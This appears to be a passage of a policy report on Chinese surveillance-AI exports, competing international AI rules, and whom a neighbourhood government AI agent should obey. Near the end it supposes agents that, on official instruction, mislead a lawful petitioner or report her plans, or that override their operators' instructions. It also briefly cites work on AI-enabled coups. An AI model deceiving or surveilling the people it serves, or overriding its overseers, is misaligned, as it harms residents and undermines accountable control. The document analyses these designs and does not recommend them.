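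China's surveillance AI still sells disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Beraja and colleagues compared it with other advanced technologies, such as robotics, and allowed for each importer's income and distance from China. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. There was almost no such pattern in American exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

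The earlier *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) found Chinese policing platforms in at least 80 countries, including France and Germany, and little relationship between a country's level of democracy and its likelihood of having one. Greitens counted countries that had adopted a full platform, which joins cameras, police records and other data in a command centre. Beraja and colleagues also counted smaller deals, and compared them with trade in other technologies. The two findings can both be true, because many democracies can be customers even if autocracies buy more than their other trade with China would predict.

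Beraja and colleagues compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years, and found that when unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The estimate is only about twice its standard error, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The measure of unrest is also broad, covering demands and disapproval as well as protests and violence. But the researchers found no similar rise in mature democracies, in purchases of American surveillance AI, or in purchases of other advanced Chinese technology.

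These deals also coincided with worse elections. The researchers think both may result from governments tightening control, and don't claim that the technology caused the decline. Of 21 countries that bought relatively large amounts from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

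The team's earlier research suggests why Chinese products might suit such buyers. Companies that won police contracts in China gained access to large amounts of data, including street-camera footage, to train their software, and they became more likely to export. Foreign buyers therefore get products developed partly for Chinese police. The trade data don't show which features buyers receive or switch on.

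### Pushed by Beijing or wanted by buyers?

One explanation for China's surveillance exports is that Beijing promotes them to gain influence. Greitens reports, from work with Edward Goldring, that a country's level of strategic partnership with China best predicted whether it received Chinese surveillance technology. China Observers also credits soft loans and industrial support for China's 51 per cent share of Africa's surveillance imports in 2023. The European Union's share was 22 per cent.

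The other explanation is that governments want the equipment for their own purposes. Greitens found in 2020 that countries with high crime rates were also more likely to adopt it. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a rapid literature review, found no reports of the Chinese state pressing developing countries to buy the technology. According to most of the reports it reviewed, the main factor in whether a country used the technology for repression was the quality of its own governance.

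The two explanations are compatible, since strategic partnerships help predict which countries buy and unrest helps predict when. Beraja and colleagues couldn't test for hidden subsidies, but they found that Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern and that Chinese investment in infrastructure didn't rise with unrest. Both findings count against the idea that Beijing simply hands out surveillance with its other projects. As the Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) argues, Chinese promotion can also shape what governments buy, even when they have local aims.

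During Xi Jinping's visit in 2018, the Philippine interior department agreed with Huawei and another Chinese company to build "Safe Philippines", a system of 12,000 cameras. A Chinese state bank was to lend 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos it would cost. The Philippine side wanted to cut crime by 15 per cent and improve response times by 25 per cent, goals that many residents would share.

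Philippine legislators worried about privacy and Chinese access to the data, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all of it. The director of a similar project in Malta promised that its data would stay there. These promises limit who can see the footage, but don't affect what the software detects. A police force that keeps a ready-made alarm for crowds will get alerts about peaceful gatherings even if no footage leaves the country. Buyers could ask for a list of every alarm and have their legislatures approve each one.

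It is unclear whether the systems reduce crime. In 2020, Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence of their effects outside China, and pointed out that the same system could both improve public safety and help a government target its opponents.

### The Fengqiao Experience in the Solomon Islands

China also exports police methods. It has signed at least 205 police and security agreements since 2006, mostly on matters such as drugs, terrorism and cross-border crime, according to the Strauss Center's *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Chinese training programmes for foreign police influence the norms those officers follow and the technology they use.

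The closest known attempt to export China's system of neighbourhood government took place in Fighter One, a village on the edge of Honiara, the capital of the Solomon Islands. In 2025 Chinese police introduced residents to household registration, community mapping and the collection of fingerprints and palm prints. *China pilots village surveillance in Solomon Islands, seeks stability* (Needham, 2025) quotes a Chinese police inspector who called the village a "first attempt" and expected the scheme to spread across the country. Reports of the pilot do not describe any AI agent.

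The village had asked for help with rowdy young people, according to Ground News' *China is testing its state surveillance model in the Pacific*, which summarises press reports. A resident of the area told Needham that order was breaking down there and that people from many provinces resisted the authority of traditional chiefs. The resident thought the scheme might help. So there was local demand for help keeping order in the village, but registering everyone's fingerprints goes well beyond that.

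Ben Hillman, who directs a centre on China at the Australian National University, told Needham that the model depends on particular social and political institutions. Fighter One had no ruling-party branch or paid grid workers to maintain the register and follow up on what it showed. Chiefs might have done some of this work, but their weak authority was one of the village's problems.

The law was also an obstacle. Devpolicy Blog's *No imported control* (2025) points out that the country's Police Act does not authorise mass data collection, biometric registration or neighbourhood surveillance. Peter Kenilorea, then an opposition politician, called the scheme an infringement of constitutional rights.

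By June 2026 Kenilorea was a minister, and the new prime minister, Matthew Wale, had promised to review the security agreement with China (PINA, *China's policing plans should be sidelined, says top Solomons minister*, 2026). Kenilorea wanted China to concentrate on economic development, and said the security field was "a little bit too crowded" for a small country. A Chinese observer accused Australia of trying to exclude China from the region (quoted in Deng, *Australian media's renewed hype over Solomons minister's remark on China 'policing plans'*, 2026). The pilot's status is unclear, but the change of government has put the wider policing programme in doubt.

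### Vietnam's commune assistants

Vietnam has most of the political conditions that were missing in Fighter One. The Communist Party leads its government down to the commune, the lowest level, and Greitens reports that Vietnam agreed with China in 2023 to cooperate on protecting "regime security". If a ruling party's local organisation were enough, Vietnam would be a natural place to copy China's neighbourhood system.

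Vietnam's recent reforms have gone in a different direction. On 1 July 2025 it abolished nearly 700 district-level units, leaving only provinces and communes. Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Leaner government, heavier burden* (2026) warns that this puts pressure on the remaining levels. Commune officials suddenly had to work out which of the districts' former duties were now theirs.

Viettel AI's *Virtual assistant for civil servants* presents an assistant that Viettel, a state-owned telecoms group, designed to search the new regulations and answer officials who ask, "Is this my responsibility?" The company mentions nearly 1.5 million officials, which is the number affected by the reform, not the number of users.

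Actual use is easier to confirm in individual places. Commune officials in Tuyen Quang province use an assistant of this kind, according to the provincial newspaper, Bao Tuyen Quang (2025). The newspaper claimed a significant improvement in public services only five weeks after the reform, too soon for much evidence. Bao Da Nang's *Applying AI to enhance two-tier government efficiency* (2025) reports that three communes in Da Nang began a pilot that lets residents scan a code and ask an AI assistant about land use, household registration or health insurance. Hanoi aims to give every official an AI assistant by 2026, according to Hoài Anh's *Each Hanoi official, civil servant, and public employee*, but this target doesn't confirm that officials have them.

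It is unclear which language models these assistants use, and none is confirmed to use a Chinese one. A Vietnamese company could build an assistant on a Chinese open-weight model, as Zetrix did in Malaysia, and officials and residents might not know.

The assistants also do a different job from China's grid systems. The one in Tuyen Quang helps officials find the law, and the pilot in Da Nang helps residents with procedures. As described, neither collects reports on households or ranks residents by risk. Vietnam was due to end the posts of its non-professional commune staff by 31 May 2026, though the government allowed communes to recruit some of them directly into the civil service, according to index.vn's *Non-professional commune-level officials may be directly recruited into civil service*. It was cutting these staff while China was trying to build a professional force of community workers,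 though the commune staff weren't equivalent to grid workers and Vietnam has other ways to watch its neighbourhoods.

A resident and an official can still want different things from the Vietnamese assistants. Someone with a land dispute wants an office to take the case, while an overworked commune official may want an answer that assigns it to the province. If that answer is wrong, the official still has an authoritative reason to send the resident away. Communes could reduce that risk by giving the resident a copy of the answer, with the regulation it cites, to show the next office.

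## Competing international rules for governments' use of AI

A resident who objects to how a government uses AI normally has to complain to that same government. International rules could give the resident another argument or another place to complain. China, the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations have all produced texts on governments' use of AI. These texts differ most over what people can demand of their own state.

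The Chongqing patent for scoring petitioners by signs such as strong emotion, angry posts and joblessness is a useful test case. European rules don't bind China, so suppose a police force in a country that accepted each text wanted to use this design.

### China's proposals since 2023

The main statement of China's position is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi Jinping introduced at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. The ministry's 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) followed at a conference in Shanghai. The chair of the July 2026 conference there issued a statement, which the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reprinted as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). None of these three documents is a treaty.

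| Subject | 2023 initiative | 2025 action plan | 2026 chair's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" | Global rules should respect "national sovereignty and developmental differences" | Countries should respect differences in "social systems and forms of civilization" |
| Development | All countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" | Poorer countries should develop AI "in line with their national conditions" | "Equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries" |
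| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Safety and controllability" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Rights of individuals | Privacy, fairness and non-discrimination | "Strictly enforce data and privacy protection" | Personal information; workers' "rights and dignity" |

None of them contains the phrase "human rights". The 2025 plan does call on countries to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, which contains human rights commitments, so a government that took the plan seriously would have to take those commitments seriously too.

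The police force could probably adopt the petitioner score without breaching any of these texts. The 2023 initiative opposes "illegal" collection of personal information, but the state decides what is legal. It also opposes bias based on "ethnicities, beliefs, nationalities, genders, etc." This list doesn't mention joblessness or homelessness, though "etc." might cover them. A petitioner might argue that counting angry posts discriminates by belief, but the initiative doesn't designate anyone to hear that argument.

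The requirement for human control is no obstacle either, because an officer who reads the alert before acting meets it. It protects people from a machine that escapes its operators' control, but not from the operators themselves. The chair's statement adds that agents need "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", but leaves open who defines them. China's domestic rules of May 2026 contain a similar requirement.

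The 2025 plan comes closest to addressing neighbourhood government. Under the plan, public bodies should be "leaders and pacesetters" in using and governing AI, and should regularly assess the safety of their systems. Its examples are healthcare, education and transport. It neither encourages nor restricts police scoring.

### The new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify it and WAICO had 38 founding members,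 Xinhua reported.

WAICO's founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia is a founder too, so the organization is not made up only of autocracies.

WAICO's principles include respect for sovereignty and for the UN Charter. The Charter makes promoting human rights one of the UN's purposes but also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, so a petitioner and the government could each find support in it. China's official accounts of the agreement mention no power to inspect members' systems or hear complaints, and the organisation is still being set up.

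The conference also produced an action plan on AI ethics. It covers the whole life of an AI system and asks countries to act "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). A government could cite those conditions to justify keeping the petitioner score.

### What the EU's AI Act would forbid

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law in all 27 member states. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and two of them prohibit practices similar to those in the Chongqing design.

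The ban on social scoring covers systems that judge people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or unrelated to the setting the data came from. The ban on crime prediction covers systems that assess someone's risk of offending based only on a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

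| Part or version of the design | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring petitioners on posts, work and housing, then sending police | Banned as social scoring, unless the police could justify the treatment |
| Predicting from a profile alone that a petitioner will commit a crime | Banned |
| Predicting that a petitioner will travel to the capital to complain | Outside the crime ban if the trip is legal, but possibly social scoring |
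| Emotion sensors where petitioners meet officials | Allowed under the rules for high-risk systems; the ban covers only workplaces and schools |
| A fixed checklist that adds up the criteria | Possibly not "AI" at all |

The Act's bans might not cover the checklist. The Act doesn't count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, and a spreadsheet following such rules could add up the checklist. Data protection law would still apply.

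High-risk uses include many in policing, public benefits and emergency calls. The Act requires suitable data, logs and human oversight for these. Public bodies must generally assess the effects on people's rights before using such a system, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved the date for these uses to December 2027, after the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The delay doesn't suspend the two bans, so it would give police more time to meet the rules on emotion sensors but wouldn't let them use social scoring.

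Most complaint sorting like Beijing's and Hangzhou's would fall outside the high-risk list. The list includes ranking emergency calls, so it would cover a call about a gas leak, but probably not a complaint about unpaid wages, even if a bad ranking left the workers waiting another month.

The Act has other gaps. It doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, but a force that also used its score for ordinary policing would lose that exemption. Police register their high-risk systems in a section that the public can't see, and each member state decides how far to fine its own authorities. The Act also doesn't stop a European company from selling a banned system to a government outside the EU, although export controls might.

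### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, assess the risks, give affected people enough information to contest important decisions, and let them complain to a competent authority. Our petitioner should therefore be able to find out about the score and challenge it. The convention doesn't ban any particular use, so the government could keep the system if the challenge failed.

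The exception for national security could remove most of that protection. Countries don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, but the convention creates no court to check that they do. A government that regards petitioning as a threat to stability could claim the exception for the whole system.

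China has not signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Wang (2026) treats this as evidence that China's practice does not match its rhetoric. The criticism is a little unfair, because only the Council's members, the EU and other states that had helped draft the convention could sign at that stage, and China had not helped draft it. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified the convention.

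European governments have also built systems that flag residents as risks. The Dutch government used one called SyRI, which combined records on tax, benefits, housing and work to flag possible welfare fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it, ruling that it was too opaque and violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court did not need a law written for AI, because people could already enforce that right against their own government and campaigners were free to bring the case.

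### American opposition to regulation

The United States has no national law like the AI Act. Under a White House memorandum of April 2025, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI, keep people in charge of it and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum excludes national security systems and doesn't cover state or city police, who would be the most likely users of a petitioner score.

President Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, but he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), by Fudan University researchers, presents the easing of the EU's rules as part of a wider Western turn from safety towards growth. China's government has an interest in that view, but the EU's delay supports it.

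### Two readings of sovereignty

Critics think China's emphasis on sovereignty shields governments from scrutiny. Wang argues that China's texts give little attention to groups outside government and make no commitment to free expression or access to information. The texts of 2023 and 2025 do invite civil organisations and individuals to help govern AI, but by discussing the rules rather than enforcing them.

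Wang also cites a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen. The China Media Project found that it repeated Beijing's views on China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. HRIC worries that China's growing role could make it normal to treat political censorship as part of AI safety.

Supporters such as Yao and colleagues argue that poorer countries could end up supplying data, buying finished products and following rules that others wrote. They report that only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital material to train a model. As a result, systems built mainly on English can misinterpret local life when governments use them in medicine, courts or public administration. Yao and colleagues also want countries to be free to take different approaches to privacy and employment. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from Tsinghua University's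 CISS, adds that AI governance shouldn't become a tool for containing rivals.

China also offers poor countries practical help, which the AI Act does not provide. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places and said that a Chinese weather warning system would be used in 30 countries, according to Xinhua (2026). A farmer facing a storm might reasonably value a warning more than a right to an explanation.

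Both readings are partly true because they concern different relationships. The right to develop AI protects a government from stronger governments and foreign companies. The petitioner needs protection from their own government, and its freedom to choose doesn't help them if it chooses the score. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said at the launch of WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The petitioner would be represented there by the government they are complaining about.

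Rules that promote development can also include individual rights. Brazil, one of WAICO's founders, has a data protection law that lets people ask for a review of fully automated decisions. China's own personal information law gives people a right to an explanation of important automated decisions and a right to refuse those made by software alone. China's international proposals could have included the same rights without copying anything from Europe.

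### Standards for city systems

Companies build products to technical standards, so standards can affect a neighbourhood system more directly than a declaration can. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, list smart cities, AI agents and biometric recognition among the subjects for standards. The ministry and its partners wanted China to have more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and to help write at least 20 international ones.

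In 2019 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Many poorer countries adopt the agency's standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own.

These standards mostly cover formats, connections and tests. One for emotion recognition might require a sensor to identify anger correctly nine times out of ten. A sensor could meet that standard and still alert the police to a petitioner who had good reason to be angry. Yao and colleagues recommend working together on data formats and connections because these are less politically sensitive. That makes sense between rival states, but common formats would also make it easier for an office to link complaint records to police files.

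The chair's statement calls for countries to recognise one another's standards, which would save poorer countries the cost of retesting products. But China's safety standard for generative AI also tests for political content, so a country that accepted a Chinese safety certificate could also be accepting the political test, perhaps without realising it.

A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the AI Act, but the standards bodies have missed their deadlines for writing them. This was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay.

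### The United Nations in November 2026

In its 2025 plan, China calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. That year the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue among governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence but don't prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and Yao and colleagues expect it to meet in New York in 2027.

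In 2021 China and the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This directly addresses the petitioner's case and goes further than anything in China's own proposals. But the recommendation is voluntary, so the petitioner couldn't take a government to court under it.

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

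Even if governments meet the deadline, the framework may not cover how they treat their own residents. Yao and colleagues advise starting with dangers that cross borders, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. Governments could agree on those more easily, but each would remain free to score petitioners within its own borders. The framework could instead repeat UNESCO's position on social scoring and let the independent overseers investigate complaints. China, the United States and several European governments would then probably insist on an exception for national security.

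## Three positions on whom such an agent should obey

International rules mostly leave each government free to decide how its AI treats residents. In China, much of the decision therefore rests with the people who buy a neighbourhood agent and write its instructions.

Suppose a subdistrict has cleared a shopkeeper's premises and paid her less than she thinks she is owed. She privately messages the subdistrict's AI agent to ask how to take a petition to the district. The subdistrict loses marks for petitions, so it has told the agent to talk people out of them.

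The shopkeeper's petition is lawful. Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to complain about officials, and forbids anyone to suppress their complaints or retaliate against them. Regulations issued by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council in 2022 require people who petition in person to go to the responsible office or the one directly above it, and allow a group to send at most five representatives. She plans to go alone, to the next level up.

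Some people would want the agent to obey official directives. Others would want it to protect the shopkeeper, and a third group would want it to follow the law regardless of what the subdistrict has told it.

### Obeying the Party's directives

The argument for obeying directives from above begins with the Party's claim, in its constitution, that it has no special interests of its own apart from those of the working class and the people. If that is true, a directive is the best available guide to what the public needs, and an agent that follows it also serves the residents it deals with.

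Wang Yunpeng applies this idea to AI in an August 2026 commentary for People's Daily Online. Wang writes that localities are promoting the principle that technology "should serve the public good", and thinks AI helps grassroots governance only when it improves services and "strengthens management rather than weakening it". Wang acknowledges the risk of algorithmic bias but doesn't discuss what should happen when stronger management makes the service worse for someone.

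Another, more practical argument doesn't require much faith in the Party's motives. Local officials can be careless or corrupt, and central rules backed by automatic records make it harder for them to ignore people.

The best evidence for this is *Making governance agile* (Li, Fan and Nie, 2023), a study of Shenzhen by researchers at Hong Kong universities. In 2019 the city's Pingshan district built a platform that merged its separate complaint channels. The software assigns each case to an office and its workers, sets a deadline, issues a warning if they miss it, and records every step they take. If several people report the same problem, the platform alerts senior officials.

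Li and colleagues call this an "AI cage" because it regulates what frontline workers do. They contrast it with an "AI colleague", which helps workers do their jobs. Their example is a software robot in Futian that finds and enters the data for drainage permits. It cut the time for each application from nearly ten minutes to one or two.

Rules that bind officials can help residents. In Pingshan, the environmental protection bureau and the housing authority used to pass noise complaints back and forth. The district now publishes a handbook that sets out which office handles what, and the first office to receive a case remains responsible until someone solves it. The district reports that the average handling time has fallen to one-sixtieth of what it was.

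Li and colleagues relied mainly on policy documents and news releases, and acknowledge that they lack rigorous evidence on public satisfaction or the AI's mistakes. They found that Shenzhen's policies focused more on benefits inside government than on benefits for the public. A cage makes workers meet whatever target their superiors set, so it would enforce a target of fewer petitions just as well as one of faster repairs.

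An obedient agent would treat the shopkeeper differently depending on whose directive it obeyed. An agent that obeyed the subdistrict would stress how long petitions take and how rarely they succeed, and keep pressing her to accept mediation. But under the national guidelines of July 2026, officials should make it easier for people to voice demands, so an agent that obeyed the central authorities would try to settle the compensation first, and tell her where to petition if that failed.

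Defenders of obedience would probably prefer the second agent, and the shopkeeper might be content with it. But the subdistrict writes the instructions, and it can cite the central policy of settling conflicts locally. The agent would need a way to tell a higher office that its orders conflict. Pingshan's automatic alerts could be a model for this, if the subdistrict couldn't turn them off.

### Protecting residents from the state

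Critics of the Party-state don't accept that its directives define the public interest. ASPI's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article on the Australian institute's report about Chinese AI, argues that China's government defines "AI safety" in a way that puts the regime's security above human well-being. Technology companies usually use the term to mean that a system reflects human values and protects people's well-being, so a chatbot that encouraged self-harm would be unsafe. The institute wants the term to cover protection from government abuse as well.

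In Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026), Oiwan Lam, the site's East Asia editor, acknowledges that Chinese AI rules since 2022 give users some fair protections and place sensible duties on companies. But few independent groups exist to check whether companies comply. The rules aim to protect national security, public order and political ideology, and Lam concludes that "there is no restriction on state power". HRIC similarly worries that censorship could pass for AI safety.

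Lam's conclusion is slightly too strong. The October 2025 guidelines do place some duties on government offices, although they give residents no way to enforce them.

An agent built to protect rights would refuse the subdistrict's instruction. It would tell the shopkeeper that she may petition, explain where to go and mention mediation as an option. It wouldn't tell the subdistrict about her plan without her agreement, and it would probably tell her that the subdistrict had wanted it to dissuade her.

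This is the best of the three outcomes for the shopkeeper if her complaint is sound. It is less clearly right if she has falsely accused a neighbour of taking a bribe, since the neighbour has rights too. Someone would have to decide how the agent balances their rights. If the developer decided, an unelected company would be overruling a public office.

The bigger difficulty is that few Chinese offices would install such an agent. ASPI addresses its proposals to democracies. It wants them to exclude politically filtered models from public purchasing, require companies to disclose hidden filters, and protect researchers who test the systems. These measures could help someone in Kuala Lumpur whose government was considering a Chinese model, but they would do little for a shopkeeper in Henan.

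### Following the law

In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues (2025) propose an agent that is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. An agent without this limit, which they call an "AI henchman", avoids illegal acts only when they might get its principal into trouble. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify, before using an agent, that it will obey the law "even when instructed not to".

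The argument concerns government in particular because the usual deterrents don't work on software. An official who breaks the law may face prison or a lawsuit, but an agent has no liberty or money to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with an American prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. A warden forges a doctor's note to withhold the medicine, and the prisoner goes partly blind. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he would have no person to sue, and the state itself might be immune.

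Supporters of law-following AI prefer law to a developer's ethical principles because people broadly agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about it. More than 40 scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. They disagreed about much of it, but few disputed that the threat of being sued would restrain AI agents working for government less than it restrains human officials, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

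A law-following agent could offer the shopkeeper mediation, since an honest offer doesn't suppress her complaint. It would refuse to tell her that petitioning was illegal or to threaten her business licence. If she asked where to petition, it would give her the right address. The subdistrict could hardly object in public, because the central authorities wrote the rules the agent was following.

The proposal is harder to defend where the ruling party writes the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values "in a republic", citing elected legislators and independent judges. In China, the legislature and the courts work under Party leadership, and courts don't strike down laws as unconstitutional. The Party's Central Committee was one of two bodies that issued the petition regulations. If a new version banned petitions about demolition,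 a law-following agent would have to stop helping the shopkeeper.

Someone also has to interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, ignoring the possibility of bribing or intimidating the judge. They point out that many rules binding the executive never reach a court. In China, the constitutional ban on suppressing complaints may be one of them, which would leave the agent with few rulings on which to base a prediction. A Party committee could also issue its own interpretation, and the agent would need to know whether to accept it.

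*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) says an AI system should clearly refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery, but it is less certain about laws that merely reflect unequal power. Letting a system choose which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law. One answer the paper suggests is to align AI with international human rights law. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, so an office could argue that the treaty doesn't apply.

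Kolt and colleagues describe obedience to law as a minimum standard. In China this standard would be useful because it would hold the subdistrict to rules the central authorities have already published. It would do much less to restrain the central authorities, who can change those rules.

The table compares what the agent would do in the shopkeeper's case.

| Situation | Agent that obeys the subdistrict | Agent that protects rights | Agent that follows Chinese law |
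|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation is available | Presses her to accept it | Offers it as one option | May offer it |
| She asks where to petition | Avoids answering | Tells her | Tells her |
| The office wants her told that petitioning is illegal | Tells her so | Refuses | Refuses |
| The office asks about her plans | Reports them | Refuses without her consent | Depends on privacy law |
| A new law bans her petition | Talks her out of it | Refuses to help stop her | Tells her about the ban |

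### Is satisfaction evidence of consent?

Defenders of obedience can point out that most Chinese people say they are satisfied with their government. *Do Chinese people support their government?*, an article in The China Project, reports that researchers at Harvard's Ash Center surveyed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016 and found them generally happier with the government than ever. The article also warns that such figures may not reflect the government's performance.

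One reason for doubt is that people may give guarded answers. Researchers try to get around this with a list experiment. They show one group three harmless statements and ask each person how many are true for them, but not which ones. A second group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the national government". Someone in the second group who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether they trust the government. If the first group's average is 1.6 and the second group's is 2.3, the difference of 0.7 suggests that 70 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

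Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, collects results from China in Hickel, in *Support for government in China*. An early experiment by Wenfang Tang lowered trust in the national government by only 4 percentage points compared with direct questions. Later studies with stronger methods found lower support:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) | Trust in national leaders | 62% |
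| Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) | Confidence in the national government | 66% |
| Nicholson and Huang (2022) | Support for the central government | 77% |
| Nicholson and Huang (2022) | Support for local government | 67% |

Some evidence suggests that fear is not widespread. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which people did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey had links to the Party. But people who already assumed officials could read their answers would have had no reason to change them. Most likely, a majority does support the national government, and direct questions exaggerate the size of that majority.

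Even sincere support isn't consent to everything an office does. The shopkeeper may want to petition the district because she trusts higher officials more than local ones. The gap between central and local government in Nicholson and Huang's results suggests she would not be unusual.

These surveys also measure trust in leaders and governments, not opinions about AI in a neighbourhood office. Lam, an editor, writes that most people in mainland China have accepted facial-recognition cameras as normal and convenient, but "in the absence of choice". This is Lam's judgement, not a survey result. If it is correct, people's acceptance of the cameras is weak evidence that they would choose them, and even weaker evidence that they would accept an agent that argues with petitioners.

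A city could get better evidence about its hotline from a list experiment, since residents who rate the service now may worry that the office will see their ratings. With 1,000 residents in each group, the margin of error would typically be about 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank subdistricts, but it would show whether a citywide satisfaction rate of 97 per cent was badly inflated. The city would also need to ask whether residents knew that AI had handled their case and whether they had felt free to take it further.

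### Does discretion protect residents?

A grid worker in the agent's place might quietly give the shopkeeper the district's address. The same worker might do so only for friends.

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied this freedom in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argued that the everyday decisions of teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect become public policy. Rules can't cover every situation, and these workers have too many cases to give each one full attention, so they develop shortcuts and decide who gets their time.

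Discretion can soften a harsh rule. In Fuyang, an officer who finds an elderly street vendor might let her sell her last vegetables before she leaves. If she stayed, the camera system would assign the case whatever her reason. Scholars at the Cambridge workshop raised a similar concern about law-following agents, noting that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. An agent that never overlooked a minor offence could make residents' lives worse without breaking any law.

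But discretion also lets officials neglect people. In the experiment on cash benefits, Chinese counties were more likely to answer residents who threatened protest, even though those residents had no greater need. Pingshan's system reduces such favouritism by giving every case a deadline and a responsible office. A resident with no connections probably gains more from that than from hoping to meet a kind official.

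Categories and deadlines don't eliminate discretion, but move much of it to the people who design them. Pingshan at first required a response within one working day, which workers could hardly manage in complicated cases, so they had a reason to send quick, empty replies. This mistake affected the whole district, far more than the few hundred households affected by one careless worker. The district later set different response times according to urgency.

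Offices could restrict the harmful kind of discretion and keep the helpful kind. Workers could spend longer with a resident, explain an appeal or delay a minor penalty, but they could not ignore a complaint or close it without asking the person who made it. Software like Futian's permit robot could give them time for this. Its users each handled more than 60 applications a day, which would take close to ten hours at nearly ten minutes each, but about two hours at two minutes each. The office could also use the time saved to cut staff, leaving residents with fewer people to ask.

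### Workers who might refuse

Cutting staff could also remove a limit on power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and some of these people may refuse an order. Advanced AI could let a small group do without them.

The three authors are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. A neighbourhood assistant is far less capable, and the Party doesn't need a coup because it already governs. But the point about refusal also applies to small abuses. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a diverse and "imperfectly loyal" workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny, and extend the argument to low-level officials with power over vulnerable people.

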